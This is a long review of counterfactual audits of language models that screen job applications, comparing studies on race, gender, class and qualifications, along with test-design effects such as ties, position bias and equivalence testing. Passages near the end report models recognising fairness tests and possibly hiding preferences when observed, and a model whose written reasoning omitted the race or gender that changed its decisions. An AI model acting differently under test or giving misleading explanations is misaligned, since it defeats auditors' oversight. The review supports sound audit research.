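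A human employer can't judge the same résumé twice under different names without noticing. Tests on employers therefore show how they treat two groups on average, but not whether a particular applicant would have got a callback under another name. Researchers can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other.

A model also returns a result for every application, whereas 83% of the advertisements in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment led to no callbacks. The number of résumés they could send depended on how many new jobs appeared each week. Kline and colleagues collected data over 13 months, with a break for the pandemic. Testing a model doesn't require vacancies or waiting for callbacks, so an employer could repeat the test whenever its screener changes.

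Building the résumés by hand is still slow. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, describes a test in which language models write them. But a model that rewrites a résumé for an older applicant, for example, may also make the applicant sound less qualified, and the test then no longer isolates age. To reduce this risk, the models write the qualifications first and add the personal details in a separate step, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using unrelated models to write and judge the résumés, in case a screening model favors résumés written in its own style. The test includes candidates who don't suit the job, which can reveal whether a personal detail moves an unqualified person up the list.

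### What a name conveys besides race

Names also suggest social class, so some employers who passed over Lakisha may have been reacting to the background they imagined for her. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the share of mothers of babies with each first name who had finished high school. It averaged 91.7% for the White women's names in their experiment and 61.0% for the Black women's names. But if class explained the gap in callbacks, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and gender. In all four groups, they received slightly fewer, if anything. This is weak evidence because each group had only nine names, but Kline and colleagues, with 19 first names per group, also found no clear differences between first names of the same race and gender.

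Models may react to names differently than people do. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models identified the race each name was meant to suggest every time. One of them also read 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in status, while another, Qwen, read none that way. No model read a White-coded name as lower in status. People read 56% of the Black-coded names that way, so some models exaggerate an association that people already make. A model may make this association without using it to decide about applicants, a distinction drawn in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026).

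Researchers who try to remove the class signal by choosing Black names common among educated families also weaken the race signal. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites work by Gaddis showing that people perceive those names as less strongly Black.

A lost callback harms an applicant called Lakisha equally whether race or class caused it. The distinction matters more for a Black applicant called Emily, and a paired test of names provides little evidence about her. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their results don't represent the average African American, who may not have such a distinctive name.

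The choice of names can also change the measured gap. In their experiment, callback rates for Black women's names ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, while the average for White women's names was 9.9%. A test that used only the name Ebony would have found almost no gap. Each name was on only about 200 résumés, so chance accounts for some of the range, but probably not all of it.

Tests of models vary a lot in how many names they use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models judge start-up founders, uses three names for each combination of gender and origin, which it acknowledges is few. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty full names per group, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses forty first names. The supplement to the 2025 version of Gaebler and colleagues' study reports that individual names had only small effects on the ratings.

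### How far a result carries

A paired test of a model covers one model version, one prompt and one set of applications. Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other settings, and results for GPT-3.5 support this warning. They found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants somewhat higher than men and White applicants, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men and White names. The two teams used different applications and questions, and possibly different versions of the model, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the result.

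The form of the question can affect a test's results more than small changes in wording seem to. When Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into another language and back, the four resulting rewordings changed the results only modestly. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports Vohra and Ravikiran's finding that the choice between rating and ranking had effects rivalling those of the applicants' demographics. Results can also change when a model is forced to choose or detects a test.

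Even if a test covered every prompt, it could still miss some disparities between groups, as Gaebler and colleagues note. A screener that deletes names and pronouns before it reads an application would pass a test of names, but it could still mark people down for a dialect or for a past job that mostly women do. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from the real applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. They therefore call the paired test a conservative measure. It can miss adverse impact, which is a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause.

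Kline and colleagues add that a test may miss bias that appears only at later stages of hiring, or among applicants who are more or less qualified than the fictitious ones. A screener with no callback gap can also still be bad at choosing qualified applicants. One that accepts everyone has no gap, and one that accepts applicants at random will have almost none in a large enough test.

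## What paired tests find about race, gender and qualifications

Paired tests have given conflicting results about which applicants language models favour, including opposite results in 2024. The largest comparison, from 2026, found that one older model favoured White and male names, while many newer ones slightly favoured Black and female names. When researchers made one applicant in a pair better qualified, many models missed the difference.

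### Early results, 2024 and 2025

Gaebler and colleagues had eight chat models rate their 801 teaching applications, each in eight versions. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. The average differences the researchers plot are no larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings are spread. The ratings might have reflected an assumption that the school district, which is racially diverse, wanted a diverse staff. But the pattern held when the researchers ran GPT-3.5 again with the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia. It also held when they left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

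*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), another early test of chat models, also found bias against men. Seven of the ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was strongest in healthcare.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite when they compared résumés with job descriptions by text similarity. They put names at the top of 554 résumés and used three embedding models to measure how close each résumé was to each of 571 job descriptions, across nine occupations. The 120 first names varied by race and gender, but the surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The researchers then tested whether each group's names appeared equally often among the closest résumés. White names appeared more often in 85.1% of tests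 and Black names in 8.6%, with no difference in 6.3%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Female names appeared more often than male names in only 11.1% of tests. Black men's names did worst, appearing less often than other groups' names in up to 100% of tests.

These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how many applicants lose out. A model that gave White names 51 of every 100 places would favour them in 100% of tests if each test were large enough. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the same data to make such results clearer to non-researchers.

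The results also depended heavily on the choice of names. In one set, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to mirror the US population. Matching the names by frequency in a different way could reverse the result, so that Black names were favored in most tests. The tests may therefore have partly measured how often a name appeared in the model's training text. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger share of the text, raised the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

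In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Each résumé combined randomly drawn work history, education and skills with a name that suggested race and gender. With so many résumés, the groups were equally qualified on average, even though the résumés weren't matched pairs. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

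Even a fraction of a point in average score can affect who gets a job, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. Black men would lose 0.30 points on average if 6 in every 100 of them scored five points lower, and anyone who dropped from 80 to 75 would miss a cut-off of 80. About 35% of all applicants would pass that cut-off. An and colleagues estimate that a Black man's chance of passing was 1.4 percentage points lower than an otherwise similar White man's, while the chance was 1.7 percentage points higher for a Black woman and 1.4 higher for a White woman.

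In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues added four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and estimated differences in hiring chances of roughly 1 to 3 points. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the team's summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

### Why the early studies disagree

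Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models rather than chat models. Chat models go through post-training, in which developers adjust a model's answers after it has learned from large amounts of text, partly to prevent discriminatory ones. The three embedding models were all built from Mistral-7B, a model trained only to predict text, and their further training mainly taught them to place related texts close together. They may therefore have kept more of the original text's associations between names and jobs than chat models do.

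Gaebler et al. and An et al. both tested GPT-3.5, and their results agree about women but not about Black men. One possible reason is that Gaebler et al. estimate a single difference for each race, averaged across both genders, which could hide a penalty for Black men. In An et al.'s figures, the same averaging puts Black applicants only 0.07 points below White applicants, because Black women's scores offset most of the penalty for Black men. Another possible reason is that Gaebler et al. used long, real teaching applications with interview transcripts, while An et al. used short, standardised résumés.

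### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao and colleagues compared older and newer models by giving them the same test, using 14 models for race and 13 for gender. In the table of their results below, a positive gap means that the model called back more White or male applicants, and a negative gap means more Black or female applicants. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

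| Model | Release | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
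| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently a slip for 2025.)

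The correction is necessary because, even if no model were biased and the 14 tests were independent, there would be a 51% probability that at least one gap passed the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The race gaps of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast and the gender gap of Gemma-4-31B pass the usual threshold but not the corrected one. That leaves seven models that favour Black names, nine that favour female names, and only GPT-3.5-turbo with a gap in the opposite direction.

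Most of the gaps are small, and only four models have a gap of more than 2 points. The largest is Claude 3 Haiku's, at 5.80 points in favour of women. That model accepted only about a quarter of the profiles, so this gap means the men's callback rate was roughly a fifth lower than the women's.

Within OpenAI's series, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to almost nothing in GPT-5.4-mini. The gender gap followed the same pattern. Other families don't show such a consistent trend. Anthropic's small model lost nearly all of its preference for women between 2024 and 2025, but its preference for Black names didn't shrink. Meta released its two Llama models four months apart. The smaller one has the largest race gap in favour of Black names and the larger one has almost none, so size may matter as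 much as date.

A gap near zero doesn't mean that a model ignores names. GPT-oss-120b accepted one profile and rejected the other in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but these decisions favoured the two racial groups almost equally often. It accepted only 13% of profiles. In about six in ten of the pairs where it accepted at least one profile, it rejected the other, although only the name differed. Some of these differences may be due to inconsistency rather than racial bias.

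The test has other limits. The models had to answer with a single word, and Gao and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-mini's step-by-step reasoning. Many of the models are also their developers' smaller, cheaper versions. An employer who uses a larger model, leaves reasoning on, or asks for a written assessment first could get different results.

### Is post-training the cause?

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. They propose that models learn a preference for White names from their training text, that developers at first overcorrected it, and that later methods came closer to neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspect post-training but call the cause unclear. Wilson and Caliskan found that models without a chat model's post-training mostly favoured White names, which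 fits this explanation.

But the reversal between 2023 and 2024 depends on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and results for GPT-3.5 conflict. Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern to Gao and colleagues, and An and colleagues found a third pattern. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024, so an update may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 also went through post-training, so the hypothesis has to be about how developers did it, which they publish little about. The finding that the 13 later models showed no significant preference for White names is better supported, at least for this prompt.

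Gao and colleagues also point out that models which favour Black names tend to favour female ones, as one would expect if a single mechanism produced both preferences. In their figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across all 13 models. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is slightly below zero, so the newer models show no sign of a common mechanism.

A direct test would run the same pairs through one model before and after post-training. Some developers release both versions. The earlier version may not follow instructions reliably, but researchers could still compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

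### Pairs in which one applicant is better

In all these tests the groups are equally qualified, so none can show whether a model picks good candidates. Castleman and colleagues built some pairs in which one résumé was better qualified than the other. They collected 186 advertisements from the hiring platform Greenhouse, mostly for technology jobs, and had a model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. A model then wrote a base résumé that met all the requirements and had none of the preferred qualifications. The researchers made worse résumés by removing one to three required qualifications, and better ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, a model reworded the base résumé without changing its qualifications. The researchers then gave the two copies different names, or awards and memberships that stated race or gender outright. In total they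 made 6,809 pairs.

They measure validity in two parts. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better candidate *c*<sup>+</sup> over the worse candidate *c*<sup>−</sup>. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it calls a tie (⊥). If *S* is the set of unequal pairs and *E* the set of equal ones,

$$\text{criterion validity}=\frac{\#\{(c^+,c^-)\in S: P_j(c^+,c^-)=c^+\}}{|S|},$$

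$$\text{discriminant validity}=\frac{\#\{(c_A,c_B)\in E: P_j(c_A,c_B)=\bot\}}{|E|}.$$

A screener that calls every pair a tie scores 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second. One that always picks a winner at random scores 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second. The next table gives Castleman and colleagues' results as percentages. The lower number in each range is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, and the higher number is for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

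| Model | Picks the better applicant, one qualification apart | Picks the better applicant, three apart | Calls a tie between equals (software engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
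| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |

Most models do well when the applicants differ by three qualifications. When they differ by one, even Claude Sonnet 4 fails to pick the better applicant in 7% to 13% of pairs. Castleman and colleagues think such close calls are common for competitive jobs. For the median model, 93% of errors are ties and 7% are choices of the worse applicant. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, choosing the worse applicant in 65% of its errors. A false tie does little harm if a recruiter then reads both applications, but a tie isn't an option when the model must pick one applicant.

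Improving a model on one of the two measures can make it worse on the other. Llama 3.3 70B is excellent at recognising equals, but mainly because it calls so many ties. Gemma 3 12B usually identifies the better applicant, but it also often prefers one of two equal applicants. When Castleman and colleagues reworded the prompt by hand, Gemma called ties between equals 89% of the time instead of 37%, but its criterion validity for software engineers fell from 96% to 69%.

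The results were somewhat worse outside the original setting. Criterion validity fell by an average of 6 points for nurse practitioners and by 9 points when the researchers started from real résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit.

Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the better résumé's only advantage was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models called it a tie. In another, one applicant had a computer science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models called it a tie, but the advertisement accepted equivalent practical experience instead of a degree. A screener scores better on these measures if it responds to whatever a résumé lists, including claims that a writer model could easily add.

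When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences. When the models could declare a tie, names made little difference. They wrongly preferred White men in 10% of pairs and the other three groups in 11% or 12%. When awards and memberships stated race or gender, the figures were 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the others. Tests that change only names may therefore understate how models react to a full résumé. But this comparison is harder to interpret than one between names, because the White men's versions, if they followed the same template, mentioned an award from an association of White or male professionals, which many readers would find odd.

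### An audit of four newer models

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method to 14 jobs in India and four models with public weights. They made 15 versions of a résumé for each job, 210 in all, and had every model judge each one 20 times. They also showed specialists in these fields pairs of résumés that differed by one qualification, with the edit highlighted. The specialists agreed with the intended order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements. Castleman and colleagues used different résumés, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be unreasonable to expect a model to score 100% on pairs this close.

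Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected lost qualifications far better than yes-or-no answers did. After they removed three required qualifications, the average score fell in 93% to 100% of jobs, depending on the model. The share of yes answers fell in 86% of jobs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 14% for Nemotron-3-Ultra. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the applicant every time. When asked to check qualifications one by one, all four models reliably detected the added ones, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing ones.

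When comparing two résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra showed position bias, a screener's tendency to favour an application because of where it is listed. Both strongly favoured whichever résumé came second, so each picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first.

Roy and colleagues found no significant differences between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and other surnames. In a parallel test with first names common among five US racial and ethnic groups, they found no significant differences for three of the models but 29 for Nemotron-3-Ultra. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Their main text reports "little or no bias" in any of the models, which understates the differences they found for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

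### Equal treatment and poor choices

A screener can pass a test for name bias without assessing qualifications at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, an audit of eight AI platforms, found that several of the models it describes as relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

Llama 3.3 70B comes close to this in the larger studies. In Gao and colleagues' test, it had no significant race gap and a gender gap of only half a point. But in Castleman and colleagues' test, it was the worst of nine models at identifying the better of two applicants who differed by one qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at that task, but it didn't pick the groups at equal rates when it had to choose between equally qualified applicants.

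A yes-or-no answer can hide both a missing qualification, as Nemotron-3-Ultra's usually did, and a slight preference for one group. An employer who switches to a finer score to catch the missing qualification may also see scores differ between names.

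## How the design of a test changes its result

Tests of language models give different results about which applicants the models favour, sometimes for the same model. Some of this variation may come from the design of the tests, which can ask for ratings or rankings, allow ties or not, and signal an applicant's race through a name or a hobby. Several recent studies vary these choices while keeping the models the same.

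### Rating and ranking the same applicants

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for charity, such as help with rent, under names that suggested race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones. When the models ranked requests side by side, Black claimants did about as well as White ones, and Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower. Both differences are tiny, but the same models could appear biased for or against minorities depending on whether the test used ratings or rankings.

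Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and two with public weights. For each field, they paired each of 12 profiles without demographic details with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed.

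Some of the rankings were open comparisons, in which the four profiles were identical except for the names. In the disguised rankings, the profiles also differed in quality, which made the names less conspicuous. The researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. The effect of race can therefore be measured by averaging many disguised rankings, but not from a single one.

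Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the callback rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 higher. In the disguised hiring rankings, Black names came 0.03 places higher than White names, with an interval from 0.15 lower to 0.20 higher.

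When the models rated job applicants one at a time, they scored Black names 0.047 points higher, about half of Lukk's figure, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This result would have counted as significant on its own, as would a similar one in lending. The models may therefore slightly prefer Black names when rating applicants individually, but there is no sign that this preference reverses when they rank applicants.

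### What a null result rules out

A test may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by planting artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and running their usual analysis. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smallest ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so in real data they couldn't have told it apart from zero. The method would therefore catch a large disparity, but these checks don't show that it would catch one as small as Lukk's.

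An equivalence test addresses small effects more directly. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect that they want to rule out, and then check whether the whole 90% interval around their estimate lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as margins: 0.067 places for rankings and 0.090 points for ratings. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small for this, so they added 600 disguised comparisons to the original 150. The combined estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which gives

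$$0.008 \pm 1.645 \times 0.027 = -0.036 \text{ to } 0.052.$$

Both ends of the interval are inside the margin of 0.067, so an average gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely for these models and profiles. The ratings are also within their margin of 0.090, but only narrowly, with an upper end of 0.084.

Passing an equivalence test is evidence that an effect is smaller than the chosen margin, not that it is zero. The hiring result also doesn't establish equivalence in lending or triage, where the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively. Vohra and Ravikiran decided to collect the extra hiring comparisons after seeing the first result. They disclose this and had fixed the margin beforehand, but the evidence would be stronger if they had also fixed the sample size at the start.

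### Ties, forced choices and list order

Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, whereas many earlier tests forced the model to choose. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much allowing ties changes the result. They wrote 20 nameless résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a short section on activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models with public weights then compared pairs of résumés.

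When the models had to pick a winner, they selected minority versions 0.39 times as often as Anglo versions, or about 28 times in 100 head-to-head pairs. When the instructions allowed ties, the gap disappeared, and seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. They found that models forced to choose overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and that models preferred a résumé with an activities section to one without. Neither tendency fully explains the gap. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first résumé gives each side one win. The Anglo and minority versions also both had an activities section. The forced choice may instead have revealed a real preference that was too weak to show when ties were possible.

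The result that matters depends on whether the employer's screener allows ties. If it does, the method for breaking them also needs testing. The same problem arises in studies that use forced choice to test whether models prefer their own writing.

Position bias can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose a screener picks the first of two equal applicants 80% of the time and ignores race. If White applicants come first in 60% of pairs, the screener picks them 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders brings their rate back to 50%.

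In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places (0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049, though the difference could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues found that other models favour the second résumé in a pair. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models on general questions about social groups. Swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

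The format of a test can even change the direction of the bias it finds. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. The models leaned towards women when they had to choose between equally good candidates, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote free-form descriptions of people. In a version about social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

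Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias, but they didn't agree on which models were worst. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), no better than chance. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and the study could have missed weak agreement. Still, an employer can't rely on one such test to choose the least biased of several leading models.

### Clues that remain without a name

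Some employers delete names before screening, but the rest of a résumé can still suggest the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, one résumé might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and temple music. The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, and so did human volunteers who saw all the clues.

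Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each version with the same résumé without the added section. They call this a forced choice, but their instructions allowed ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the versions for all four ethnic groups beat the résumé without the section, and the Chinese versions did best. In occupations with a fairly even mix of men and women, the win rates were 64.8% for Chinese versions, 60.8% for Caucasian, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't reliably reduce the differences.

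So allowing ties doesn't always remove a gap. Language may be one reason this result differs from Chen and Xiao's. Chen and Xiao listed only English on every résumé, while Tan and colleagues varied the languages. When Tan and colleagues changed only the languages, the Chinese version still came first in all four models, although its lead over the last group ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. They had excluded advertisements that required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a recruiter there could reasonably see Mandarin as useful even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. The gap may therefore partly reflect the value of Mandarin as a skill.

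Deleting the languages wouldn't hide an applicant's background either. In Chen and Xiao's test, models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases from the activities and interests alone. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model. An employer could delete the whole section, but would then lose any information it contains about the applicant's experience.

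A model may recognise an applicant's background without letting it affect the score much. When the same models scored each résumé separately, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most models also shortlisted every applicant, so their yes-or-no answers couldn't reveal a preference.

The choice of clue can even reverse the apparent bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four clues that a user was Black or White: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two clues gave significant racial gaps in opposite directions. A test that used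 only one clue would have shown a different direction from the majority of clues 32.4% of the time.

A test's result can depend on whether the model infers race from the clue it is given. GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black in 99.3% of cases after an explicit statement, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% after a first name, depending on the list of names. Models identify race much more reliably when researchers show them a full name and ask which race it suggests, but they may not make that connection while judging an application. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names and didn't measure whether the models inferred race from them, so weak recognition could have contributed to their null result. Dialect also changes the wording of a request, so in tests that used it, the models may have been responding to the wording rather than to race.

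### When a model recognises the test

Four identical résumés under four ethnically distinct names don't look like real applications. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models, in a new conversation, the requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. The models identified all the open comparisons as fairness tests when given a list of possible purposes, and did so 89% of the time without one.

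The models also called a tie in every open comparison, even when the names all came from the same group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They described those same-group comparisons as fairness tests just as often as the others. The models might have called ties because the qualifications were identical, or because they recognised a test and hid a preference. The experiment can't show which, since identical qualifications and a recognisable test always occurred together. Either way, a comparison that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference that might affect real decisions, where applicants are rarely identical.

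Disguising a comparison seems to keep models from recognizing it as a fairness test, although the evidence depends on how researchers ask about its purpose. When the models chose from a list of purposes that included "fairness test", they picked it for 70% of disguised comparisons. But they also picked it for 74% of similar comparisons with no contrast between groups, so the list probably suggested the answer. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of disguised comparisons and no single profiles as fairness tests.

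Lukk had models divide $10,000 among people asking for help. When the comparison was open, with only the race suggested by the names differing, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the comparison was disguised by making the requests differ too, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averages the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation increases such an average, and this variation can be larger when the requests differ.

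*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers in a donation task. If recognizing a test has a similar effect in hiring, a screening model will look fairer in an obvious test than it is in actual use.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

Many tests use a short prompt with little information about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. They used real IT résumés with changed names and told the models not to discriminate. With the short prompts, the models showed little or no bias. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White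 ones when the prompt included details about Meta. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

The details interacted unpredictably. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a racial or gender gap appeared, it favoured Black or female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The gaps may have appeared because the added details moved more candidates close to the cut-off, where a slight preference can change the decision.

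The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who reads a screener's explanations could still miss the bias.

For models with public weights, Karvonen and Marks could intervene in the model itself. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for text about Black people and for text about White people, and took the direction from one average to the other. If **u** is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replaced each internal list **v** with

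$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}-b)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Every list then has the same value, *b*, along that direction, so the model can no longer use it to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, while the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by up to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced gaps that arose when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college instead of a Black name, which suggests that the model had been responding to race and not only to the college's prestige.

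### Why large tests find small gaps

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant preference, but Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test and found that many newer models slightly favoured Black and female names. The table compares racial gaps across studies, where a positive number means a preference for Black applicants.

| Study and models | Format | Gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models together | Yes or no, short prompt | −0.2 points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
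| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models together | Rating from 1 to 5, short prompt | +0.047 on the scale | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Gao and colleagues, 13 newer models separately | Yes or no, company named | +0.1 to +3.0 points | Significant for seven models |
| Karvonen and Marks, three commercial models | Yes or no, company described in detail | +6 to +9 points | Varies with the prompt |

Sample size explains much of the conflict. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, each model made 120 yes-or-no hiring decisions about Black names and 120 about White names. Changing one decision moves a model's gap by 0.83 percentage points, more than the entire gap for nine of the 13 newer models in Gao and colleagues' test. Pooling the five models gives 600 decisions per group, so the overall gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision.

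The pooled interval still looks too narrow to include a gap of the size typical in the larger test, but it is based on only 12 hiring profiles. If most of them were clearly good enough or clearly not, a slight preference would almost never change the decision. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements, which probably produced many more borderline cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, which can show a preference even when the decision stays the same, do slightly favour Black names.

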